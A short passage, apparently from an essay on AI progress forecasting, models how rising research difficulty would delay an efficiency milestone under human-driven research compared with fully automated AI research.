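A mild rise in difficulty would delay this milestone by about two years if nobody spent more to offset it. Only a very steep rise would delay it by decades, and nothing in the horizon data so far resembles the last row. The same modest slowdown would matter far more after research is automated, because there may be no growing human workforce or budget to offset it. If people increase their research effort 2.3-fold a year, lowering r from 2 to 0.5 increases the time for ten doublings of efficiency from about 4 years to 17. If AI does all the research on a fixed number of computers, the same change increases it from about 2 years to nearly 700.
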